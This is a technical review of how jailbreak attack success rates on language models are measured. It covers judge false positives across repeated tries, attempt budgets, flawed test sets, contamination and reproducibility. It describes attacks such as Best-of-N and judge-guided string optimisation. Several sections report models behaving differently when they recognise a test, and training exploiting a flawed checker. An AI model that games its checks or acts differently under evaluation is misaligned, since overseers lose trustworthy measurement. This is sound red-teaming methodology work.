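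Answers to other kinds of request can be useful to an attacker without being accurate. A fake news story is supposed to be false, and an abusive message can hurt its target whether or not its claims are true. StrongREJECT's six categories include both disinformation and hate. To measure real harm, a tester would have to ask whether the story could deceive someone or whether the message is abusive, and would need to check facts only where the attacker depends on them.

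## Repeated attempts and searches guided by a judge

Many attacks don't stop at one response. They ask again, or alter the prompt and ask again, and the tester counts a test request as broken if the judge flags any of the responses. The judge therefore gets many chances to make a mistake on the same request. If every response is harmless and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of $N$ responses is

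$$1 - (1 - \text{FPR})^N$$

With an FPR of 1% and 100 tries, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| FPR per response | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Missed successes don't accumulate in the same way. If an attack works half the time, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 will almost certainly flag at least one real success over ten tries. More attempts therefore raise the request-level ASR, even if the judge tends to miss successes on single responses.

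The 63% is a worst case for an average FPR of 1%, because it assumes the judge errs equally often on every request. If the judge instead had an FPR of 10% on ten requests out of 100 and never erred on the other 90, the average would still be 1%, but after 100 tries at each request it would have wrongly flagged only about ten requests.

Real judges can produce far fewer false positives than the table suggests. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent 100 unmodified HarmBench requests up to 1,000 times each to a Llama 3 model protected by Circuit Breakers. The StrongREJECT judge flagged at least one response for 13% of the requests. An FPR of 0.1%, spread evenly across requests, would have led it to flag at least one response for 63% of them. On this model, the judge's false positives were either rarer than one in 1,000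 or concentrated on a few requests.

### Real risk also grows with attempts

A persistent attacker can resend a request thousands of times and needs only one useful answer, so part of the rise in success rate with repeated attempts is real. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each try, for every request. After 100 tries per request, it will have broken about 9.5% of the requests. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 1% would count about 67% as broken. Both figures rise with the number of tries, so the shape of the curve doesn't show how much of the 67% is real.

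The same formula is often misused to predict real risk. When Beyer and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the judge counted 12% of them as successful after one try, 31% after ten, 56% after 100 and 71% after 1,000. If every request had a 12% chance of success on each try, the figure would have been 72% after ten tries and almost 100% after 100. The actual curve is flatter because some requests succeed within a few tries and others almost never do.

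Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If a tester has measured the ASR after $n$ tries per request, their forecast for a larger number $N$ is

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

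The exponent $a$ is small when many requests are nearly impossible to break. If 60% of requests break within 100 tries and $a$ is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 80%. If every request had the same chance of breaking on each try, the forecast would be over 99.9%. In the paper's tests, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

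However, the success chances in this model depend on the attack, the target and the judge. The formula forecasts what the judge will report after 1,000 tries, including any false positives that accumulate.

### Waiting for a mistake and steering towards one

Attacks use judges in two ways, and different judge errors matter for each. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps a response that the judge flags. The judge's verdicts don't affect what the attack tries next, so the attack finds the judge's mistakes only by chance. Other attacks use the judge's scores to guide the search. REINFORCE-GCG, for example, tunes a string of characters to elicit responses that the judge scores as harmful. If the judge reliably overrates a certain kind of harmless text, the search can come to favour strings that elicit it.

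The clearest evidence for the second danger comes from a related field, training models on rewards from an automatic checker. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training against a flawed checker raised the share of answers the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. By the end, nearly 98% of the accepted answers were wrong. All five runs followed the same pattern.

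*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that a systematic error does damage if the model can find what triggers it. When the word "python" triggered false acceptance, the share of problems the model solved on its first try fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time. Best-of-N would encounter an error like that within a few tries, so a judge that is safe to use in attacks that train a model may be unsafe in best-of-N attacks.

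These experiments change the model's weights, whereas most attacks change only a prompt and have less room to exploit the judge. But people who build strong attacks know about the risk. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited weaknesses in the scoring.

In red teaming, the evidence that judge-guided searches steer towards judge errors is mixed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string, with REINFORCE-GCG, its judge-guided version. On Llama 3.1 8B, the JailJudge classifier had an AUROC of 0.64 on responses to GCG and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, on responses to REINFORCE-GCG. Steering towards judge errors would produce this drop, but the result covers only one judge on one model.

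The same study also followed several attacks as they optimised their prompts. Neither human-rated harm nor the judges' scores rose consistently, and later responses were no easier to judge. The researchers suggest that the attacks may be optimising for noise in the judge. But if the attacks were getting better at fooling the judges, the judges' scores should have risen consistently.

People labelled only flagged responses, so these flat lines show the average harm of a flagged response at each stage, not how many responses were flagged. An attack could produce ten times as many harmful answers by its last step without changing that average.

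Beyer and colleagues' results fit this explanation. As the string-appending attack progressed, Llama 3.1 8B refused less often, but the answers it did give did not become more harmful. The judge-guided version produced much the same result with either the HarmBench classifier or StrongREJECT as the judge.

Randomness in the judge's verdicts can also inflate a search's ASR. A language model with a temperature above zero may label the same response harmful once and safe the next time. A search that stops at the first harmful verdict will tend to stop on verdicts that were harmful by chance. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) compared counting a success after one harmful verdict with requiring ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. With the judge's temperature set to zero, the two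 rules gave the same ASR.

They describe the difference as inflation, but they had no human labels, and some of the lost successes were probably real. If a judge correctly flags a harmful answer 95% of the time, that answer has only a 60% chance of getting ten harmful verdicts in a row, whereas a systematic false positive would pass all ten.

Using the same judge to guide the search and score the result can make the problem worse. For Best-of-N with the larger of two Llama Guard judges, Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the judge's temperature only during the search moved the final attack success rate by up to 30 points. They attribute this to noise compounding when one model is used for both tasks. The other attacks they tested were much less sensitive, and the test set was very small, with some results based on only ten requests.

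### What several flagged responses are worth

In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest raw ASR of any attack but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. Whether or not this correction is sound, the reversal shows how much of Best-of-N's lead depended on false positives, which it also had the most opportunities to produce.

One flagged response out of thousands is weak evidence. Several are stronger. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that $N$ flagged responses include at least one real success is

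$$1 - (1 - \text{precision})^N$$

| Precision | 1 flagged response | 3 | 10 | Number needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 59 |
| 22% | 22% | 53% | 92% | 13 |
| 54% | 54% | 90% | Over 99.9% | 4 |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. This is sensible, but the percentages in the table are too optimistic when the judge repeats the same mistake. Suppose a tester asks the bakery's chatbot for its secret recipe ten times, and the chatbot only restates the request each time. If the judge mistakes restatements for compliance, the tester will have ten flagged responses and no recipe. In the extreme case where the flagged responses to a request are always either all real or all false, ten of them provide no more evidence than one.

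Precision also varies between requests. If a model never gives a harmful answer to one request, a judge with an FPR of 1% will still flag about ten of 1,000 responses to it. Because the formula uses the average precision of the whole test, it would then give a high chance of a real success when the actual chance is zero.

Beyer and colleagues checked whether their own gains from repeated sampling were real. Two people labelled 400 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. Some came from tests with a single response per request, and others were the only flagged response among many, the kind most likely to be false. Precision was 59% for the first group and 54% for the second, so taking many samples made a flagged response only slightly less trustworthy. Both figures are far above the 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used the same judge. Differences in the attacks, the number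 of tries and the labelling rules may explain the gap.

Beyer and colleagues then corrected their ASRs. For the string-appending attack on Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the ASR from 32% to 25% with one response and from 65% to 62% with 50. Their stated method was to multiply by the precision of 59%, which would give 19% for one response, not 25%. The 62% depends on the assumption that errors are independent, so it may be too high, although they call their corrected figures a conservative lower bound.

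A gain remains even under a harsher correction. If the flagged responses to each request were either all real successes or all false positives, and precision were 54%, the ASR with 50 responses would be about 35%, still well above 19%. The calculation is rough because these precision figures pool several attacks and models, but judge error alone is unlikely to explain the gain from repeated sampling.

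### Unequal attempt budgets

Because both real and false successes accumulate over repeated attempts, an ASR means little without the attempt budget, the number of responses an attack may draw for each test request. The typical budgets that Beyer and colleagues list for published attacks range from one response, drawn at the end of a long optimisation, to as many as 10,000 for Best-of-N. An attack that rewrites requests in the past tense draws 20, and one that refines prompts with a second model draws up to 90.

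Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a comparison between two of these extremes on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which resamples the model under different output settings, had an ASR of 89%, against 31% for the string-appending attack. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, while the string-appending attack drew one. A request that succeeds on only 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also have tried 392 of the 500 strings that the string-appending attack produced during its search.

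The original experiment had one safeguard against accumulated false positives. A separate scoring model selected one of the 392 responses, and the judge evaluated only that one. But the scorer had the same kind of training as the judge and probably shared many of its errors. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the judge to make the selection instead, the ASR was only modestly higher.

They also tested whether the output settings made the model more vulnerable. With one response per request, the ASR stayed near 20% under almost all settings. With 49 responses per request, it rose with the temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a small chance on each try grows quickly over 49 tries. Most of the method's apparent effectiveness therefore came from repetition.

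Repeating an unmodified request can rival much more elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 test requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, unmodified and at a temperature of 2.0, and the judge counted the attack as successful for 83% of them. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests with about 50 tries each. Its best method reached 88% on this model and most stayed below 60%, although that study used a different judge.

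Some of the successes counted in the 83% may be false positives. Beyer and colleagues found that at temperatures well above 1.0, Llama 3.1 8B soon became incoherent and its attack success rate, as judged by StrongREJECT, fell sharply. Chouldechova and colleagues used a trained classifier instead of StrongREJECT, and nobody labelled the responses by hand. Some of the 160 requests were also harmless to begin with. The result is good evidence that jailbreak studies need a resampling baseline, but weaker evidence that the model gave harmful answers to 83% of harmful requests.

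Changing the budget can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, using a language model given the StrongREJECT instructions as the judge.

| Attack | Original set-up | ASR | Revised set-up | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fiction | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewording by the target model | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

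Rewording went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because rewording also had only one starting point instead of five, and each revision in a search depends on the one before it. The ranking of target models can change too. Under the string-appending attack, Beyer and colleagues found Gemma 3 1B safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one response per request (25% against 32%) but less safe with 50 (73% against 65%).

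Nguyen and colleagues' test of unmodified requests shows how repetition and judge error combine. With one response per request, the target model, Llama 2 7B, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses to each of 50 requests, the ASR was 100% under the refusal-phrase list, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT judge.

Much of the 50% is probably real, because the researchers' informal reading, which gave 42%, largely agreed with the judge on the cases it had flagged. A model that refuses once may therefore still comply on a later try. In principle, though, false positives alone could produce the 50%. If the judge scored all 100 responses to each request, an FPR of 0.7% would be enough, even if none of the responses were harmful.

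Both groups recommend comparing an attack with unmodified requests sent the same number of times under the same settings. An attack that breaks 40% of requests in 100 tries looks powerful if Llama 2's baseline is measured with one response per request, which gives 0%. With 100 responses per request, the baseline rises to 50%, and the attack appears useless. Using the same number of tries also gives the judge as many chances to err on the unmodified requests as on the attack. Its false positives still won't cancel out if the attack produces more of the garbled or off-topic text that the judge tends to misread.

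## Test requests that are harmless, duplicated or already known to the model

Comparing an attack with unmodified requests only makes sense if those requests are harmful. A poor set of test requests makes the results unreliable even when the judge is perfect.

### Harmless requests labelled harmful

The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues resampled come from Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks, which used ten requests for each of 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, Chu and colleagues measured ASRs from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and ASRs reached 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content. One adult-content request was for an explanation of how adult websites' paid subscriptions work.

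Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. They concluded that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and clearly be allowed for two. Many of the requests ask whether the model can do something, such as write policy proposals for a candidate, without naming the candidate or the policies. A reply that says yes and requests details contains no campaign material. Llama 3 refused the one request whose answer would clearly break the policy.

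Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. A strict reader could still count the borderline cases as violations, because the policy also forbids "facilitating" political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed only this category in detail, so the share of all 160 requests that are harmless is unknown.

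Suppose 20 of 100 test requests are harmless, and a model answers all 20, along with four of the 80 harmful ones. A judge that checks only whether the model complied would report an ASR of 24%, although the model failed on only 5% of the harmful requests. Better safeguards could not bring the ASR below 20% unless the model started refusing harmless requests. A judge that checks each response against a policy would report 4%, which is slightly too low because the harmless requests still count in the total.

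Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of requests across categories, so a model may face the equivalent of a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate. A higher ASR in one category may therefore only mean that its requests were easier to get answered.

Maple and colleagues screened requests for the MLCommons benchmark by sending about 12,000 candidate requests to 12 models. They kept those that received at least two unsafe responses, ranked them by how many models had responded safely, and took the top 75 for each type of hazard. Two people then chose 24 from each set of 75, favouring requests with a clear hazardous purpose.

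The human step matters because the automated steps relied on the benchmark's own judge, which tends to flag too many responses. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses at random, about 12% of harmless requests would have responses from two or more of the 12 models flagged. Many of these requests would then rank highly, since most of their responses would count as safe.

### Near-duplicates

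A test set can also contain many versions of the same request. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for duplicates in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. They converted each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored the similarity of every pair, with 1 as the maximum. More than 45% of the requests had a near-identical partner, with a similarity of at least 0.95, and more than 11% had an almost exact copy, at 0.99. When they kept one request from each group with a similarity above 0.9, only 207 of the 520 remained.

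Some repetition is normal when every request concerns the same subject, but AdvBench has far more of it than GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the GSM8K problems were unique, compared with about 11% of AdvBench requests. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, and all 200 of its standard requests counted as unique at a threshold of 0.9.

Duplicate requests can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Golchin and Wetter argue that they make models look safer, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. But they have the opposite effect when an attack works on the repeated request. Suppose 40 of 100 requests are versions of one request and the other 60 are all different. If an attack works on all 40 versions and six of the other requests, its ASR is 46%, but only 11% (7 of 61) when the repeated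 request counts once. If it fails on all 40 versions and still works on the other six, its ASR is 6%, which rises to 10% when the repeated request counts once.

Duplicates also make results look more precise than they are. If the 520 AdvBench requests behave like 207 independent ones, the true confidence interval is about 1.6 times as wide as the usual formula gives. A judge that misclassifies one response may also misclassify its near-copies, producing a cluster of false findings.

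A random sample from a test set with duplicated requests can still contain several versions of one request. Choosing a small, varied set by hand avoids this, but the small number of requests makes the results less precise. For example, an attack success rate of 20% on 50 requests has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%.

Test sets also overlap. Golchin and Wetter found that 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests came directly from AdvBench, so results on the two sets are not fully independent.

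### Requests the model has met in training

Public test requests can end up in a model's safety training, directly or as near-copies. The model may then refuse the familiar wording but still answer the same request when it is worded differently. This problem, called contamination, makes the ASR too low. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train against open requests, and optimise against open judges, without making a model more robust.

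The simplest check looks for shared text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran this check on the training data for *InvThink*, their method for training models to list possible harms before they answer. They removed capitalization and punctuation, split the training data into every run of 13 consecutive words, and searched for those runs in StrongREJECT's 313 test requests. None of the 7.1 million distinct runs matched.

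This rules out long verbatim copies, but not paraphrases or copies of requests with fewer than 13 words, such as "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" It also covers only the data that Kim and colleagues added, not what the underlying Qwen3 8B model had already learned. The trained model produced no harmful answers in 300 responses to StrongREJECT requests, but general caution may explain part of that result, because the model also refused 36% of the harmless requests in another test.

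*PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, reports that 37 of the 440 basic requests in the SORRY-Bench test set also appear in its training data, because both draw on public safety datasets. Those 37 requests have a limited direct effect on the results. If the model complied with 20% of the other 403 requests and refused all 37, its overall compliance rate would be 18.3%. Near-copies could add to the effect, and an exact-match count would miss them.

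A second method is to paraphrase the requests. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) machine-translates each request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. It looks for a version that differs enough from the original, but not too much, and a language model then checks that the intent is the same. Every target model receives the same paraphrases.

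Paraphrasing a request can raise ASR even if the model has never seen the original, so a rise alone doesn't prove contamination. A better test would also paraphrase comparable unpublished requests. If ASR rose from 5% to 20% on the public requests and from 12% to 18% on the unpublished ones, the nine-point difference between the two rises would be a better estimate of contamination's effect than the full 15-point rise.

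There is little direct evidence that contamination lowers the ASRs of target models. The largest gap between results on public and new prompts comes from safety filters, which are separate models that screen prompts for harmful content. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while that of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

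Young suggests contamination as a possible cause, but the two sets also contain different kinds of prompts. Many of the public prompts were jailbreaks collected in 2022 and 2023, while over half of the new ones presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, which may have made them harder to recognise. The public set also included harmless prompts, which a filter can classify correctly without having learned anything about attacks.

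Golchin and Wetter's main experiment has a similar limitation. They rewrote requests to avoid overtly alarming language while keeping the harmful intent. Attacks then succeeded on a large majority of requests for all ten target models, up from low or moderate rates. This is good evidence that refusals depend heavily on wording, but it doesn't show whether the models had learned to refuse specific test requests or alarming words in general. The rewriting could also change the setting of a request, which can itself act as a jailbreak.

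Private test sets avoid some of these problems. AILuminate, the safety benchmark behind the MLCommons jailbreak test, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. A large gap between a model's scores on the two sets would suggest contamination, if the sets were equally difficult. But for the jailbreak test, Maple and colleagues took their requests from the public set and kept only the attacks and the finished attack prompts secret. They plan to use the private set in future versions.

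A model can also learn to refuse the typical form of a jailbreak, whatever the request inside it. In the MLCommons results, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues list refusal based on the attack's form as one possible explanation, along with real robustness, failure to understand the disguised request, and effects of the judge or the output settings. A tester could check this by putting harmless requests inside the same attacks. If the model refuses those too, it is probably reacting to the form.

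### Attacks built with the model under test

An attack usually works best on the model it was developed on. If a benchmark uses that attack to compare the model with others, the model will look more vulnerable, even if every recorded success is real.

MLCommons excludes from testing any model that helped to build its attacks, but it missed one. Maple and colleagues disclose that one of the 11 attacks used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and that a compressed version of the same model was among the eight they tested. They discovered the overlap after collecting the responses and kept both the model and the attack.

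They also calculated how much that attack could matter. Let $R$ be the model's rate of unsafe responses across all 11 attacks and $r$ its rate under the affected attack. If each attack supplies an equal share of the responses, removing the affected one lowers the overall rate by

$$R - \frac{11R - r}{10} = \frac{r - R}{10}$$

The change is largest when the affected attack always works ($r = 1$), so its limit is $(1-R)/10$. For a model with a 40% unsafe rate, the limit would be six percentage points. Maple and colleagues report that a change within this limit would not alter the Qwen model's grade.

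They also disclose a second overlap, which the limit doesn't cover. They chose the attack settings with the highest ASRs across three models, one of which was the compressed Qwen model. That could have raised its unsafe rate under every attack. The effect is probably modest, because the choice also depended on the other two models and used about 15 separate requests. For the next version, they plan to compare the underlying models instead of the provider's names for them.

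Reusing test requests causes a similar bias. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks scored on the requests used to develop them from attacks scored on new ones. Suppose a tester tries 20 jailbreak templates on the same 50 requests, and each template has a true success rate of 10%. If the templates' results are independent, the best-scoring template will, on average, have a measured ASR of about 18% by luck. Testing that template on new requests would remove this advantage.

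### Models that recognise a test

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes mention there that the user may be testing them. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) measured how often this happens in three open models with 32 billion parameters. On 100 HarmBench requests, 22.9% of responses from QwQ showed signs that the model recognized a test, compared with 13.0% from Qwen3 and 7.1% from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

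To see whether recognizing a test affects compliance, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognition and edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken it. On HarmBench, this changed how often the models mentioned a test in their reasoning, but the researchers saw no significant change in how often the models carried out the harmful request. They caution that their judge may have missed subtle differences.

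They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks that required calling a tool, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had one version that named a real organisation and one that named an obviously fictional one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often the models carried out the tasks.

| Model | Fictional name, unedited model | Real name, unedited model | Real name, recognition weakened | Real name, recognition strengthened |
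|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 69.7% | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 | 37.5% | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

All three unedited models complied more often when the name was fictional, so a test full of placeholder names can overstate how often a model would comply with the same request naming a real organisation. Recognition itself does not consistently raise or lower compliance. Weakening it made QwQ comply less and Qwen3 comply about twice as often, which reversed which of the two complied more.

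These figures need some caution because the edits may have changed other behaviour too, and for Qwen3 both edits raised compliance. The scoring program also counted any non-empty tool call as a success, so a useless document, or one clearly labelled as fictional, could count.

Comparing responses that mention a test with those that don't gives weaker evidence. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) took reasoning that contained a sentence mentioning an evaluation, kept or removed the sentence, and let the model continue. In both cases, the model was more likely to refuse if its later reasoning mentioned a test. In one group where the sentence stayed, it refused 46.5% of the time when it mentioned a test again and 44.9% when it didn't. According to the paper, this doesn't show that mentioning a test causes refusal, because the requests or lines of reasoning that lead a model to mention a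 test may also make it more likely to refuse.

A tester therefore can't correct an ASR by subtracting the share of responses that mention a test. If 20% of responses mention one, and recognizing a test affects only those responses, recognition could have raised or lowered the ASR by at most 20 percentage points. The effect could be larger if recognition also changes responses that don't mention a test.

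If a model refuses a jailbreak prompt because it looks artificial, the measured ASR may still be accurate for that attack, since the model may also refuse a real attacker who sends the same prompt. But the ASR may not apply to real use if the model reacts to something found only in the test, such as a fictional company name.

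## Whether a reported jailbreak works again

A model may refuse when a tester repeats a reported jailbreak, even if the original finding was correct. Of the four likely explanations in this table, only the last makes the original finding a false positive.

| Why the jailbreak did not recur | Was the first finding real? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies only some of the time | Yes, though the success may be rare | More tries under the same settings |
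| The second tester used different code or settings | Yes, under the original conditions | A rerun with the original code and settings |
| The model or its filters changed, or the tester used another model | Yes, on the original model at that time | A rerun on the original version, if it still exists |
| The judge misread the first response | No | A person reading the saved response |

The saved response is the best evidence of whether the judge made an error, because that is the response the judge scored. Suppose a tester attacks the bakery's chatbot 100 times and the judge flags one response. If that response contains the secret recipe, the jailbreak is real but rare, even if later tries fail. With a success rate of 1%, one more try would have a 99% chance of failing, and there would be a 37% chance that another 100 tries all failed. The tester would need 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing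 the recipe again.

A jailbreak that is reported again on a rerun may still be a false positive, because a judge that misreads one kind of response will misread it every time. The judge can also miss real successes on a rerun. With a true positive rate of 0.90, it would miss one in ten, so a jailbreak that always works would sometimes seem to have stopped working.

The attack success rate (ASR) can stay the same from one test to the next even when the individual findings don't repeat. If an attack has a 5% chance of working on each of 1,000 requests, it will work on about 50 requests in the first test and about 50 in the second, but only two or three requests will be in both groups.

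### How often refusals change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary when the request stays the same. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, without any attack, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

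A request "flips" if its responses don't all get the same label. On average across the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped within the five responses at temperature 0, and 19.4% flipped at temperature 1. Over all 20 responses, 24.9% flipped. Many of these flips were only between refusal and partial compliance. The 24.9% falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as full compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

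A model can respond differently to the same request even at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most likely next word, because tiny differences in how graphics processors do the arithmetic can change the output. At this setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same response all five times for 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

Some flips occurred because the judge, Claude, sometimes labeled identical texts differently. It ran at its default temperature of 1.0. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times, yet nine of those requests still flipped. Larsen therefore concludes that judge noise caused at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, noise could have produced about 51 flips. Llama gave five identical responses to each of 643 requests, and only one of those requests flipped,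 so the amount of noise depended heavily on the text being judged.

These flip rates describe plain requests, most of which the models refused every time, so they don't show how often a jailbreak recurs. The 454 pairings of a model and a request that produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 responses are more relevant. For the median pairing, the expected number of tries before such an answer was two. Successes in this data therefore tended to recur quickly, but 20 responses will usually miss a failure that happens once in 100 tries.

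### Three samples and rare failures

Larsen also estimated how many responses a tester needs for each request, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target and a larger Llama model as the judge. A single response had the same label as the majority of the 20 responses for 92.5% of requests. Taking the majority of three responses raised agreement to 95.1%, and taking the majority of ten raised it to 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed, a single response matched the majority of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends at least three responses per request for benchmarks, more at higher temperatures, and ten or more for deployment decisions.

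This is good advice for learning what a model usually does but poor advice for finding rare failures, because it treats the majority label as the truth. If a model refuses 18 times and complies twice, the "correct" label is refusal, and a single sample in which the model complies counts as a mistake. The majority of three responses drawn from those 20 would be a refusal about 98% of the time, so three samples would look very reliable. But they would include at least one of the two harmful answers only 28% of the time.

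| Real success rate per try | Chance that three responses include a success | Responses needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,995 |

Even 20 refusals in a row rule out only fairly high success rates. A jailbreak that works 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about one test out of 20. The table also assumes a judge that makes no mistakes, but a real judge could produce a false positive on each extra response.

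### Rebuilding an attack from its paper

A second tester often has to write new code for an attack, and a mistake in that code can look like a failure of the jailbreak. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) automated this work with language models that read a jailbreak paper, write code for the attack and check it against the paper's description. The team rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with help from the original code and eight from the paper alone. For each attack, they chose one published result and matched its test requests, target model, settings and judge as closely as they could.

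On average, the rebuilt attacks' ASRs were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. High and low results cancel out in that average, so it reveals little about any single attack. The mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, was 5.7 points. The gaps ranged from 16 points below the published ASR to 20 above, and 24 of the 30 were within ten points. (Three of the gaps in the results table don't match the ASRs listed beside them. Recalculating those three raises the mean absolute gap to 5.9.)

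Chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If the true ASR is 80%, two tests of 50 requests each would differ by about six points on average, or somewhat less if both used the same requests.

These results are evidence against the view that most published jailbreaks fail to reproduce, but only for attacks rerun on the model the original paper tested. That model was GPT-4 or GPT-4o in 28 of the 30 cases. The project also left out attacks that need access to a model's weights, such as those that use the model's gradients to optimise a string of characters.

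When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published figure, a second agent searched for the cause and repaired the code. Results that were far too high got no extra repair, so the procedure favoured reproduction in this respect. Six attacks went through the repair step, which narrowed their mean gap from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without it, the average across all 30 would have been one or two points below the published figures instead of slightly above them, so the repairs don't explain the overall agreement. But repairing only the shortfalls makes the overshoots harder to interpret. The largest overshoot came from a rebuilt attack that was partly a different attack, because it retried more persistently than the original.

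Small details in the code can decide whether an attack seems to work. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The mean ASR was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. One multi-turn attack lost 48.6 points without the code, and a tester who had only the paper might have concluded that the reported result was exaggerated. The attack that fell 16 points short did so even with the original code and the same core logic. Fang and colleagues suspect that differences in message formatting and length limits caused the gap.

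Where a model runs can also affect the ASR. Chao and colleagues ran the same open models on their own machines and on a hosting service, and found that ASRs differed by up to three percentage points. They list the test date and type of hosting for every entry on their leaderboard.

The agreement in *Jailbreak Foundry* does not show that the original findings were real. Fang and colleagues kept each paper's definition of success, and its judge where they could, so a systematic judge error would recur. Suppose an attack really works on 40% of requests, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. The expected ASR is 54% in both the original test and the repeat, and a third of the findings are false each time. Because an ASR can recur exactly even when the answers are useless, these results don't conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who reran published attacks and got mostly useless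 answers.

For three of the attacks, the check is slightly more independent, because people judged the original responses and GPT-4o judged the new ones. The published ASRs were 94%, 92% and 73%, and the new ones were 88%, 87.8% and 75%. These similar totals make a large judge error in those three papers less likely, although people and GPT-4o could still disagree on individual responses.

### Patched models and other targets

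A jailbreak can also stop working because the provider has changed the model or the filters around it. Chao and colleagues reported a probable case in 2024. They optimised strings of characters against Vicuna, an open model, and added them to requests to OpenAI's models. The ASR was 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. After they published the strings, the ASR on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, so almost all of the fall must have been on GPT-3.5.

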